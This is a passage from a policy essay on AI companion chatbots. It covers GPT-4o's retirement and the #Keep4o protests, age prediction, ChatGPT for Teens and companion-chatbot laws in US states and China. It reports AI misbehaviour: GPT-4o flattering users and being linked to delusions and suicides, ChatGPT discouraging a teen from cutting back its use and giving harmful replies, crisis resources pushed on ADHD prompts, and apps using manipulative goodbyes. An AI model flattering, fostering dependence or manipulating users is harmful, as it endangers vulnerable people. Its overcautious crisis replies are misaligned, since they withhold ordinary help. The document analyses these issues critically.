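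People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models, a reason the announcement left out. By then OpenAI faced 13 consolidated lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing. The Human Line Project, a group that supports people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-linked delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o. This count can't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous per user than other models, because for much of the period it was the model most ChatGPT users talked to.

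### What the protesters wanted

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and about 6% did both. A user who had named their companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others complained of losing a creative partner for their business without warning.

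Lai also tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice protested differently. A program searched each post for words about lost choice, demands about rights or consent, and expressions of grief or friendship. The table groups the results by how strongly the post described the loss of choice.

| How the post describes the loss of choice | Posts | Demands rights | Expresses grief or attachment |
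|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implicitly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Posts that described the change as forced were over three times as likely to demand rights, but no more likely to express grief. The highest rate is based on only 16 posts, and people who call a software update "forced" may also be more inclined to talk about rights. The #keep4o movement's press release cites these numbers as proof that removing choice predictably causes revolt, but Lai reports only an association.

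Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for the model's return. A fifth objected to routing and similar interference with the model's behaviour, and only 1% demanded compensation.

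The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts in Wu's study into these categories. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing it with one human coder's work on 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good. The coding of demands hasn't been checked, so those exact percentages may change. But in both studies, many protesters objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to what they lost.

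### The charge of paternalism

Lai quotes one poster who compares OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know better what the child wants, and another who says choosing whom to talk to is a basic right. Neither had a legal claim to GPT-4o, but by Shiffrin's definition OpenAI still acted paternalistically if it substituted its judgement about their interests for theirs.

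The retirement seems to have been partly paternalistic. Low use was a business reason, but if the people briefed on the decision described it correctly, OpenAI also wanted to push users towards something safer for them, which was a judgement about their lives. Limiting legal risk may have been a motive too. OpenAI's announcement gave only the business reasons, so users could not dispute the others.

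Routing users to another model fits the charge of paternalism better. The user had selected a model, was paying for it and could still see its name on the screen, and OpenAI replaced it because of what the user was feeling. Most people would probably accept, as soft paternalism, a switch that lasts only while the system checks whether someone is suicidal. But if the system switches models whenever an adult says "I love you" to a chatbot, it overrides a choice that may be well informed.

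OpenAI could reply that users preferred GPT-4o partly because it flattered them, so the company was not overriding an independent judgement. The trials of warm and agreeable chatbots partly support this reply. But OpenAI trained the model to be liked and sold access to it for months after acknowledging the problem. It therefore has a duty to fix the model and is poorly placed to lecture users for liking it.

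### Did the newer models have less empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations with ten user messages each. The scripts included a bereavement, a lonely retiree and a user trying to start a romance. They ran every script five times on each of GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

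| Quality scored | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. The later models were better at noticing danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6. In a script about a 17-year-old who self-harmed, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

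These results support OpenAI's view that GPT-4o was worse at spotting people in danger, though they don't show that later models were safer in every way. They are weaker evidence that the protesters imagined the change. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with human ratings. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room to show a difference. The two later models are small, and neither is GPT-5.2, which most ChatGPT users had moved to by the time GPT-4o was retired.

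A script also can't capture the particular companion that many users missed. Rui's owner had built up shared jokes, a history and a manner of speaking with him over many conversations, and a new model could score 9 for empathy without sounding anything like him. That empathy might not console someone who missed Rui, just as a bereaved husband would not be consoled to learn that another woman was as kind as his wife.

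### What distress at a loss can show

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he learned that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o. He told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. The founder of the Human Line Project said that many of the model's users were "still in their delusion". Estrella's tears don't show whether the bond was good for him, because a deluded person would also cry at losing the model.

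Distress at losing a companion shows that the attachment was strong, but not whether it was making the person's life better. People grieve when a good marriage ends, and they also suffer withdrawal when they give up alcohol. Sometimes an attachment both helps and harms the same person. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who used an app to role-play as a prince protected by a female knight. The role-play gave him peace and a freedom that he didn't always feel in real life, but he also thought about it constantly. He deleted the app for the sake of his wife and children, and afterwards he felt empty and "broken".

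To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the attachment had displaced before it ended and how the person was doing some months later. Forum posts rarely include either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their data were snapshots, so they could not follow anyone from loss to recovery. The two-week trial of giving up AI can't provide this information either, because few of its participants are likely to have had an AI partner.

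The distress people feel when a companion is withdrawn matters morally, even when nobody can interpret it. The withdrawal harms people who did nothing wrong, some of whom have few others to turn to. De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

Yet users' distress can't entitle them to block a companion's withdrawal. If it did, a company could make any product impossible to withdraw by making people dependent enough on it. Distress is a strong reason for a company to end a companion carefully, but a weaker one for never ending it.

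### Where users go

Critics often warn that restrictions drive people to services with fewer safeguards. There is good evidence that some users switch services. One person quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote that their companion had started on GPT and was "running in Kindroid", a companion app. Another had "partially" recreated a companion on Google's Gemini. After the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users tried to rebuild their partners elsewhere.

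Others tried to keep GPT-4o itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were building their own versions through OpenAI's API, the connection that lets outside software use a model. OpenAI left the API unchanged on the day of the announcement. Wu found that OpenAI removed the API version closest to ChatGPT's on 17 February, although an older version from November 2024 remained. A home-made companion presumably lacks ChatGPT's routing and crisis messages unless its owner adds them, and few people who left ChatGPT to avoid its routing would do so.

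The number of people who moved is unknown. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few stories of migration. Lai suggests that people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o had nowhere to take it. But people who had already switched to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o, so the hashtag probably undercounts them. None of these studies compared the safeguards of the old and new services, or checked whether the people who moved came to more harm. The warning is plausible for home-made versions but unproven for other alternatives, which include major services with their own safeguards, such as Gemini.

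### Ways to make an ending easier

A company can easily give notice before it changes or withdraws a companion. In August 2025, one user mourned a companion called Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye", which even a week's warning would have allowed. But notice doesn't prevent protest. OpenAI announced the February retirement two weeks ahead, which gave people time to organise as well as to grieve, and Wu found that posting peaked around that retirement rather than around the sudden removal in August.

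A gradual change gives people time to try the replacement while they still have the original. GPT-4o's six extra months as a paid option worked somewhat like this, although routing disrupted them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also propose a "sunset mode", in which the companion talks with the user about the coming change. This could be kind or creepy, depending on who decides what the companion says. The #keep4o movement alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o in its last weeks to describe the move to a newer model as positive, and calls this gaslighting. A companion that tells a grieving user to see the change as positive is promoting its maker's product. It would be better for the companion to say when the change will happen without trying to talk the user out of being sad.

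Exporting chats and memories lets people keep a record, but it can also prolong the loss. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a new chatbot, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to restore the companion, while those who thought it was final tended to look back and move on. For someone who believes the companion was the model, as Rui's owner did, an export preserves the transcript but not the companion.

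Only continued access would satisfy such users. Some of them want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone could run it. The company could then no longer take the model away, but it also could not correct it or step in when it encourages a suicidal user. Keeping the model inside ChatGPT for existing adult users would preserve that oversight, but the company would bear the cost and the model's known faults would remain.

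People who ended the relationship themselves generally reached more closure than people who had it ended for them. One person who chose to leave had agreed on strict rules with a separate, non-romantic assistant, including no last message and no replacement character. Another had realised through the companion that they were transgender, and left to live that life offline. People who chose to leave may have coped better because they were ready to. If so, a company can't produce the same result by urging users who aren't ready to press a "say goodbye" button.

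Nobody has tested any of these measures against an abrupt ending. For now, the main reasons to offer notice and export are that they cost little and let users decide how to say goodbye. An emergency could justify skipping the notice, for instance if a new version began encouraging suicide. OpenAI kept GPT-4o running for six months after first trying to retire it, so it would have struggled to argue that a few more weeks' notice was too dangerous.

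## Does separating adults from minors settle the question?

OpenAI has often answered the charge of paternalism by promising adults more freedom once it can tell them apart from minors. This answer works only if the main reasons for limiting romantic and sexual chat concern minors. When OpenAI planned erotica for adults to keep that promise, many objections were about the adults themselves.

### Why age stands in for capacity

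Mill and Feinberg left adults free to make bad choices because adults can normally understand a choice, weigh it and act on their own judgement. This ability, which philosophers and lawyers call capacity, is what matters morally, but no company can observe it directly in hundreds of millions of users. Examining each person would be slow and intrusive, and whoever ran the exam could abuse it. A date of birth is much easier to establish, and an age limit applies to everyone alike. It also only delays a choice. A 17-year-old who can't have an AI girlfriend can have one within a year, whereas a rule against lonely people could shut someone out for life.

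Teenagers do differ from adults in relevant ways. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites known differences in how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotion. Developmental psychologists generally find that reasoning in calm conditions is close to adult level by about 16, while self-control under strong emotion matures later. A 16-year-old may therefore be able to explain that a chatbot cannot love anyone and still be unable to stop using it.

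Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, recommended in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 use companion apps. Its later assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, explains that adolescents are learning to tolerate disagreement, risk disappointment and deal with other people's moods. A companion that is never tired, busy or hurt gives them no practice at this. This argument is weaker for a divorced man of 58, who has had decades of practice, though he may be getting out of the habit.

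These differences are all between averages. Some 16-year-olds have better judgement than some 40-year-olds, so a limit at 18 excludes some people who could have chosen well and admits others who can't, such as a man having a manic episode. It also groups together minors of very different ages. Common Sense Media's testers found no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, yet a user who turns 18 loses the protections all at once.

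### A higher age limit for AI partners

Some people would set the minimum age for having an AI partner well above 18. One proposal puts it close to 30, with possible exceptions for people who have clinical depression or who pass a test of psychological maturity. Its supporters argue that the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in self-control, keeps developing until about 25, and that many people in their early twenties don't yet know themselves well.

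Brain development is gradual, so it can't show that the limit should be 30 rather than 22. In most countries a 25-year-old may marry and have children, and it would be odd to trust someone to choose a spouse but not to use a chatbot that they can delete at any time. A 12-year wait is also a serious restriction, because it covers the years in which many people look for a partner. To justify it, supporters would need evidence that AI partners do much more harm at 25 than at 35.

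Exceptions based on maturity would require testing people individually, which age limits exist to avoid, and exceptions based on psychiatric diagnosis would require people to disclose a diagnosis to use a chatbot. The developmental evidence better supports mild measures for young adults, such as a clearer warning or a chatbot that is more reserved by default.

### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

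In August 2025, Altman said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, which he gave as an example of a product that might raise revenue but work against the company's long-term goals. A month later, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) set out the principle "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but "if an adult user asks for it, they should get it". It would not flirt with teenagers even if they asked.

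In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films. He added that OpenAI would help users reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

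Altman had not warned his staff about the announcement, which came only hours after OpenAI introduced its new advisory council on wellbeing and AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, all eight members objected. The company had already told them that it meant to go ahead. While preparing the launch, OpenAI also parted ways in disputed circumstances with Ryan Beiermeister, its head of product policy and a critic of the plan, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* describes.

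The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 9 March OpenAI postponed it again, saying that other work mattered to more users. It added, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Six months later there was still no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

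### Which objections were about minors?

If OpenAI had an age check that no teenager could fool, it could answer the council's warning that minors would find a way in and Cuban's doubt that the company could "age gate successfully enough". It could also answer Jenny Kim, a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), who asked how OpenAI would keep children away from adult material.

Even a perfect age check would not address the council's other warning, that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Employees worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Cuban feared psychological damage to young adults as well as children. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* quotes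 a senior employee who left over the plan as saying that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

Other objections were commercial or technical and had little to do with dependence. Some investors thought the feature offered "relatively small upside" for the damage it could do to OpenAI's reputation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. But OpenAI's stated wish to study emotional attachment suggests that the decision was partly paternalistic.

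The danger to suicidal adults is serious, but it is not specific to erotic chat and is mainly a reason for better crisis safeguards in every mode. The fear that erotic chat will displace adults' relationships is plausible but largely untested, since the large trials studied ordinary conversation. OpenAI was right to tell the Financial Times that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". Waiting won't produce that evidence, so OpenAI would have to study adults who already use other companies' erotic chatbots, or run a trial with volunteers whose age it had verified.

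### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. Users who say they are 13 to 17 go straight into the version for teenagers. For everyone else, a model estimates whether the account belongs to a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists as signals the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to treat the user as under 18. The estimate can also change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for years can end up in the teenage version.

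Reports of the system's error rate give different numbers because they draw on different newspapers. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the system took about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Financial Times put the error rate above 10%. Engadget's summary doesn't say which kind of error this was, but both newspapers may have been describing the same measurement, since 12% is above 10%. The Next Web rounded the error rate to 10% and inferred that one in ten users might be misclassified, but the Journal's figure doesn't support that inference because it covers only minors. OpenAI says the system performs in line with industry standards.

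The Journal also reported that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If 12% of them passed as adults, the number would be:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000 a week

Twelve million is a rough upper estimate of how many minors could have reached an adult mode that relied on age prediction. Some of them will have given their real age, which puts them in the teenage version whatever the model predicts, and some of the others would not have looked for erotica.

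OpenAI could identify more of these minors by flagging accounts on weaker signs of youth, but it would then wrongly flag more adults too. The table illustrates this with 100 million minors and 900 million adults, which roughly fits the billion weekly users claimed for ChatGPT in September 2026. Only the 12% rate comes from reporting, and the other rates are hypothetical.

| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
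|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12%, or 12 million | 2%, or 18 million |
| Strict | 4%, or 4 million | 8%, or 72 million |

In this example, the strict threshold keeps another 8 million minors out of the adult version and puts another 54 million adults into the teenage one. Adults outnumber minors by nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults affects many people. The strict threshold may still be the right choice if the harm to a minor is severe and an adult can easily correct the mistake. But nobody can judge the trade-off without knowing how many adults the system wrongly flags, and none of these reports gives that figure.

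Both kinds of error occur. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them as young teenagers would for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies. A week may be too short for a system that learns from habits over time, but OpenAI's stated policy is to choose the safer version when it has incomplete information, which surely covers a new account whose user claims to be 13.

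### What a wrongly classified adult must do

An adult placed in the teenage version can still use ChatGPT but loses romantic and sexual role-play. Someone with an AI husband could therefore suddenly lose him because the hours they use ChatGPT led OpenAI to predict that they were a minor. To restore access, they can select "Verify age" in the account settings, which takes them to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

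In January 2026, OpenAI promised that adults would always have a "fast, simple way" to correct a mistake. By late 2026, according to its help page, age verification was not available to every account. If a new age prediction moves adults out of the adult version, they can verify at any time, but others have to check whether they are eligible. Most people cannot verify in advance just to avoid the prediction unless the option is open to them.

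Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits the loss of privacy, but users must still trust two companies with proof of who they are to unlock an account that may contain their sexual fantasies and their doubts about their marriage. Altman called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought they were worth it.

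Age prediction reduces privacy even for people who never see Persona, because the system analyses adults' habits to find the children among them. Checking everyone's documents would avoid that analysis but burden every user. This already happens in places such as Italy, where OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* describes verification as a legal requirement. Checking only people who ask for erotica would burden far fewer, but asking would itself reveal a sexual interest, and an adult may refuse to hand over an identity document because they don't want that interest on record.

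### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI gathered its protections for minors into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features that it switches on for users it knows or believes to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also promises break reminders for teens and more alerts for parents who link their account to their child's.

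In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media's research institute on the day of the launch, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky supported separate versions for minors in principle but wanted evidence that the protections worked. The institute then compared ChatGPT's answers to more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half from before the launch and half from after, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

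ChatGPT kept to the clearest limits, refusing explicit sexual role-play throughout and turning down a tester who confessed to a crush. But when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same reply it had given before the launch.

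The crisis protections did worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that needed a referral to a crisis service or other medical help. ChatGPT gave a referral for 77% of them before the new teenage version launched and 74% after, and the share of answers naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version did not necessarily cause the decline.

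In December 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that the share of harmful replies to teenage accounts rose to 82% when its researchers disguised risky requests. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) takes its title from one reply to an account set up as a 13-year-old's. The 82% figure reflects what a determined user can get out of ChatGPT rather than what a typical teenager sees, but determined teenagers are the ones an age limit on romance would have to stop.

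### Should adults have the same protections?

In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues that OpenAI should not confine these protections to teenagers. He says the company has admitted that it knows which features cause attachment and how to switch them off, but leaves them on for adults because attachment is profitable. People who love a chatbot use it more and are less likely to switch to a rival. In his view, removing these features would not make ChatGPT less useful as a source of information.

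Elgan is right about safeguards that take nothing from adults. Adults should have working versions of them for the same reasons as teenagers. ChatGPT doesn't restrict any adult's freedom by giving a suicidal user a hotline number. Adults would also lose nothing if chatbots left out requests like "Tap a star to rate it on the App Store", which one of Common Sense Media's testers received an hour into a conversation about disordered eating.

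The limits on romance and expressions of feeling are different, because some adults have asked for what these limits remove. A company can switch a feature off for teenagers without admitting that it harms adults, just as a cinema can turn a 12-year-old away from a violent film without admitting that the film is bad for the child's parents. A company needs less evidence of harm to restrict minors, because they are less able to judge the risk and will outgrow the restriction. For adults, the UK trial of warm and cold chatbots found that warmth increased attachment but had no measurable effect on wellbeing. ChatGPT might be just as informative without affection, but many of the adults who protested over GPT-4o wanted it for company.

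Elgan's point about profit still supports making AI reserved by default and letting adults change that, much as Altman proposed in September 2025. Adults who worry about their own attachment should also be able to turn on the limits meant for teenagers.

### Older people and people in crisis

If age is only a stand-in for capacity, companies might look for other signs that an adult needs protection. Old age is a poor sign because most 80-year-olds still have adult judgement, whereas nearly all 13-year-olds lack it. An 80-year-old also can't outgrow a restriction as a minor can. Dementia does impair capacity, but often for some decisions before others.

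To find users with dementia, a company would have to search conversations for signs such as repeated questions or lost words. The resulting guess about someone's health would be far more sensitive than a guess about their age, and a wrong one would be insulting as well as inconvenient. A better approach would let people, while they are well, authorize a relative to set limits for them later, so that the company would not need to diagnose anyone.

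People in crisis have the strongest claim to different treatment, but only while the crisis lasts. If a company marked a man as vulnerable after one night in crisis, he might still be getting cautious, clinical replies a year later without knowing why. People who expect such a label may also hide their distress. Some ChatGPT users may have learned to do this to avoid safety routing.

Common Sense Media's tests suggest that a system can easily respond to a diagnosis as if it were a crisis. Its experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for crisis resources, but ChatGPT supplied them for 27. If it treated adults the same way, someone who mentioned their ADHD while asking for help with a messy flat might repeatedly receive crisis information, and might stop reading it before they ever needed it.

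Once an adult has proved their age, OpenAI can stop estimating it, but nobody can prove that they will never be in crisis. Watching for a crisis therefore means monitoring intimate conversations for as long as the person uses the product. This is less intrusive if the system responds only to what the user is saying now and doesn't add anyone to a list of vulnerable people.

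## What do laws require when the user is an adult?

Most laws on companion chatbots leave adults free to use them as they like. American states mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Limits on romance and manipulation mostly protect minors. China goes much further. It forbids companies to make adults emotionally dependent and sometimes requires companies to contact an adult's relatives.

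### American state laws

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Washington's and Oregon's will follow on 1 January 2027. The table draws on Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), which sets out the wording of three of the laws side by side, and on Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello's *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026), which covers New York.

| State | Telling adults it is AI | Reminders for adults | Crisis protocol | Limits on manipulation | Extra notices for minors |
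|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law) | At the start | Every three hours | Yes | None | None |
| California (SB 243) | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | None | Yes | None | AI and break reminder every three hours |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | None | Yes, with further help if the risk continues | Minors only | AI and break reminder every three hours |
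| Washington (HB 2225) | At the start | Every three hours | Yes, including for eating disorders | Minors only | AI reminder every hour |

California and Oregon require a notice to adults only where someone could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person. This is soft paternalism, like Mill's example of warning someone about an unsafe bridge. New York and Washington require the notice for everyone, including a woman who has had a Replika husband for three years and knows he is a chatbot. If she talked to him from 7 p.m. to 1:30 a.m., she would see the notice three times in New York and probably never in California.

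A three-hour reminder reaches only very heavy users, and it may miss some of them. Gluck notes that California's rule for minors covers "continuing" interactions but doesn't specify how long a pause restarts the timer. If other states' laws don't specify this either, someone who sends 300 messages a day in short bursts might never get a reminder.

Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (June 2026) lists eleven states with such laws. Seven require reminders every three hours for adults: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. MultiState also reports that some states apply protections designed for minors to every user so that companies don't have to check ages. Adults in those states don't have to share identity documents, but they lose access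 to anything the protections block.

The laws differ on which chatbots they cover. California exempts chatbots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity, which seems to leave ChatGPT covered because it has many other uses. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" similar purposes, so Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot for social and emotional use. Oregon's definition is narrower still, covering systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, keeping up a personal dialogue and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. An assistant that only answers what people ask may fall outside it, even if a user loves it.

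All eleven states require companies to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to a crisis service. Oregon also requires "additional intervention" if the user keeps expressing such thoughts, but doesn't define the term. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the duty to users who talk about harming others. A referral is a light intervention for an adult, who can ignore it.

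The clearest difference between the law's treatment of minors and adults is in Washington's limits on manipulation. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House version of the bill, lists eight techniques that companies must take reasonable steps to avoid using on minors. They include excessive praise meant to create attachment, simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, encouragement to withdraw from family, and requests for purchases to keep the relationship going. A company could use any of these on a 19-year-old without breaching that part of the bill, although general consumer protection law still forbids deceiving customers of any age.

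The legislature had good reason not to extend the whole list of eight techniques to adults, because one of them is "mimicking romantic partnership", which many adults have asked their chatbot to do. But few adults ask for a companion that makes them feel guilty for going to bed, and the legislature could have protected them from that while still allowing romantic chatbots.

The bill does limit adults' role-play in one respect, by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from claiming to be human, even when the user asks. This protects someone who is really confused, but it may also force a chatbot out of character when an adult asks their fictional fiancé, mid-story, whether he is real.

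Injured users can sue under the California, Oregon and Washington laws. All three laws also require companies to publish their crisis protocols and report, in some form, how many crisis referrals they made. California's reports, which begin in July 2027, will show how often companies displayed a hotline number, but not whether anyone called it or whether seeing it helped.

### China's measures

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, and exempt customer service, work assistants and education if these involve no such interaction. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, gives the text article by article. The main duties towards adults are:

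- **Dependence:** Companies must not pander to users excessively and so induce emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships.
- **Manipulation:** They must not use psychological manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- **Disclosure:** They must make clear that the user is talking to AI, and repeat this prominently if the user shows signs of excessive dependence.
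- **Time:** They must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Exit:** They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not prolong the conversation to keep them.
- **Emergencies:** They must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when a life is clearly at risk.

Summaries of China's rules differ on who must get the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties owed to users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence that covers any user's continuous use, and Just Security also says it applies regardless of age. An adult who shows no sign of dependence should therefore get the reminder too.

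The scope of the ban on inducing dependence is less clear. In both City-Yuwa's and Latham & Watkins's versions, the offence seems to require damage to the user's real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the elements with "or", so inducing dependence would be enough on its own. The difference matters most for isolated people. A company that deliberately made a man with no friends or family dependent on its chatbot might not break the narrower rule, because he would have no relationships to damage.

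The exit rule addresses the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. It takes nothing away from adults, since it applies only once they have asked to leave. Companies must also give notice before closing a service, where possible, and let users copy and delete their chat records. Notice and the ability to copy chats were among the measures that might have made the loss of GPT-4o easier.

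The emergency rule is much more intrusive. Companies must require users to register and supply information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. They must alert that person if a user is clearly in danger of suicide, or if the user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss. A man whose emergency contact is his mother might not want her to learn that he has lost his savings, or that he has an AI boyfriend. The measures require companies to protect privacy but don't specify how much companies may tell the contact.

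The draft published in December 2025 was stricter in some ways. It required a human operator to take over the conversation if a user said they were going to harm themselves (English translation in Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). The legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (cited in Singer and Sheehan, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026). The final measures replaced the takeover with a softer duty to help (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026).

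The draft also banned services that simulate an older user's relatives, but the final rules dropped this ban. The final article on older people requires companies to guide them in healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly to their requests for help. An 80-year-old widow may therefore talk to an imitation of her husband, which the draft would have stopped anyone from offering her even if she understood exactly what it was. The regulators were right to drop the ban, because old age is a poor sign of incapacity. However, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, notes that separate draft rules on digital humans would regulate the use of a dead person's likeness.

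The final measures became stricter for minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.

Adults may still have a virtual partner, but not a sexually explicit one, because the measures forbid companies from generating pornographic content for anyone. The same clause prohibits content that violates "socialist core values". A ban on these grounds looks more like legal moralism than paternalism.

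### How China's rules affected adults

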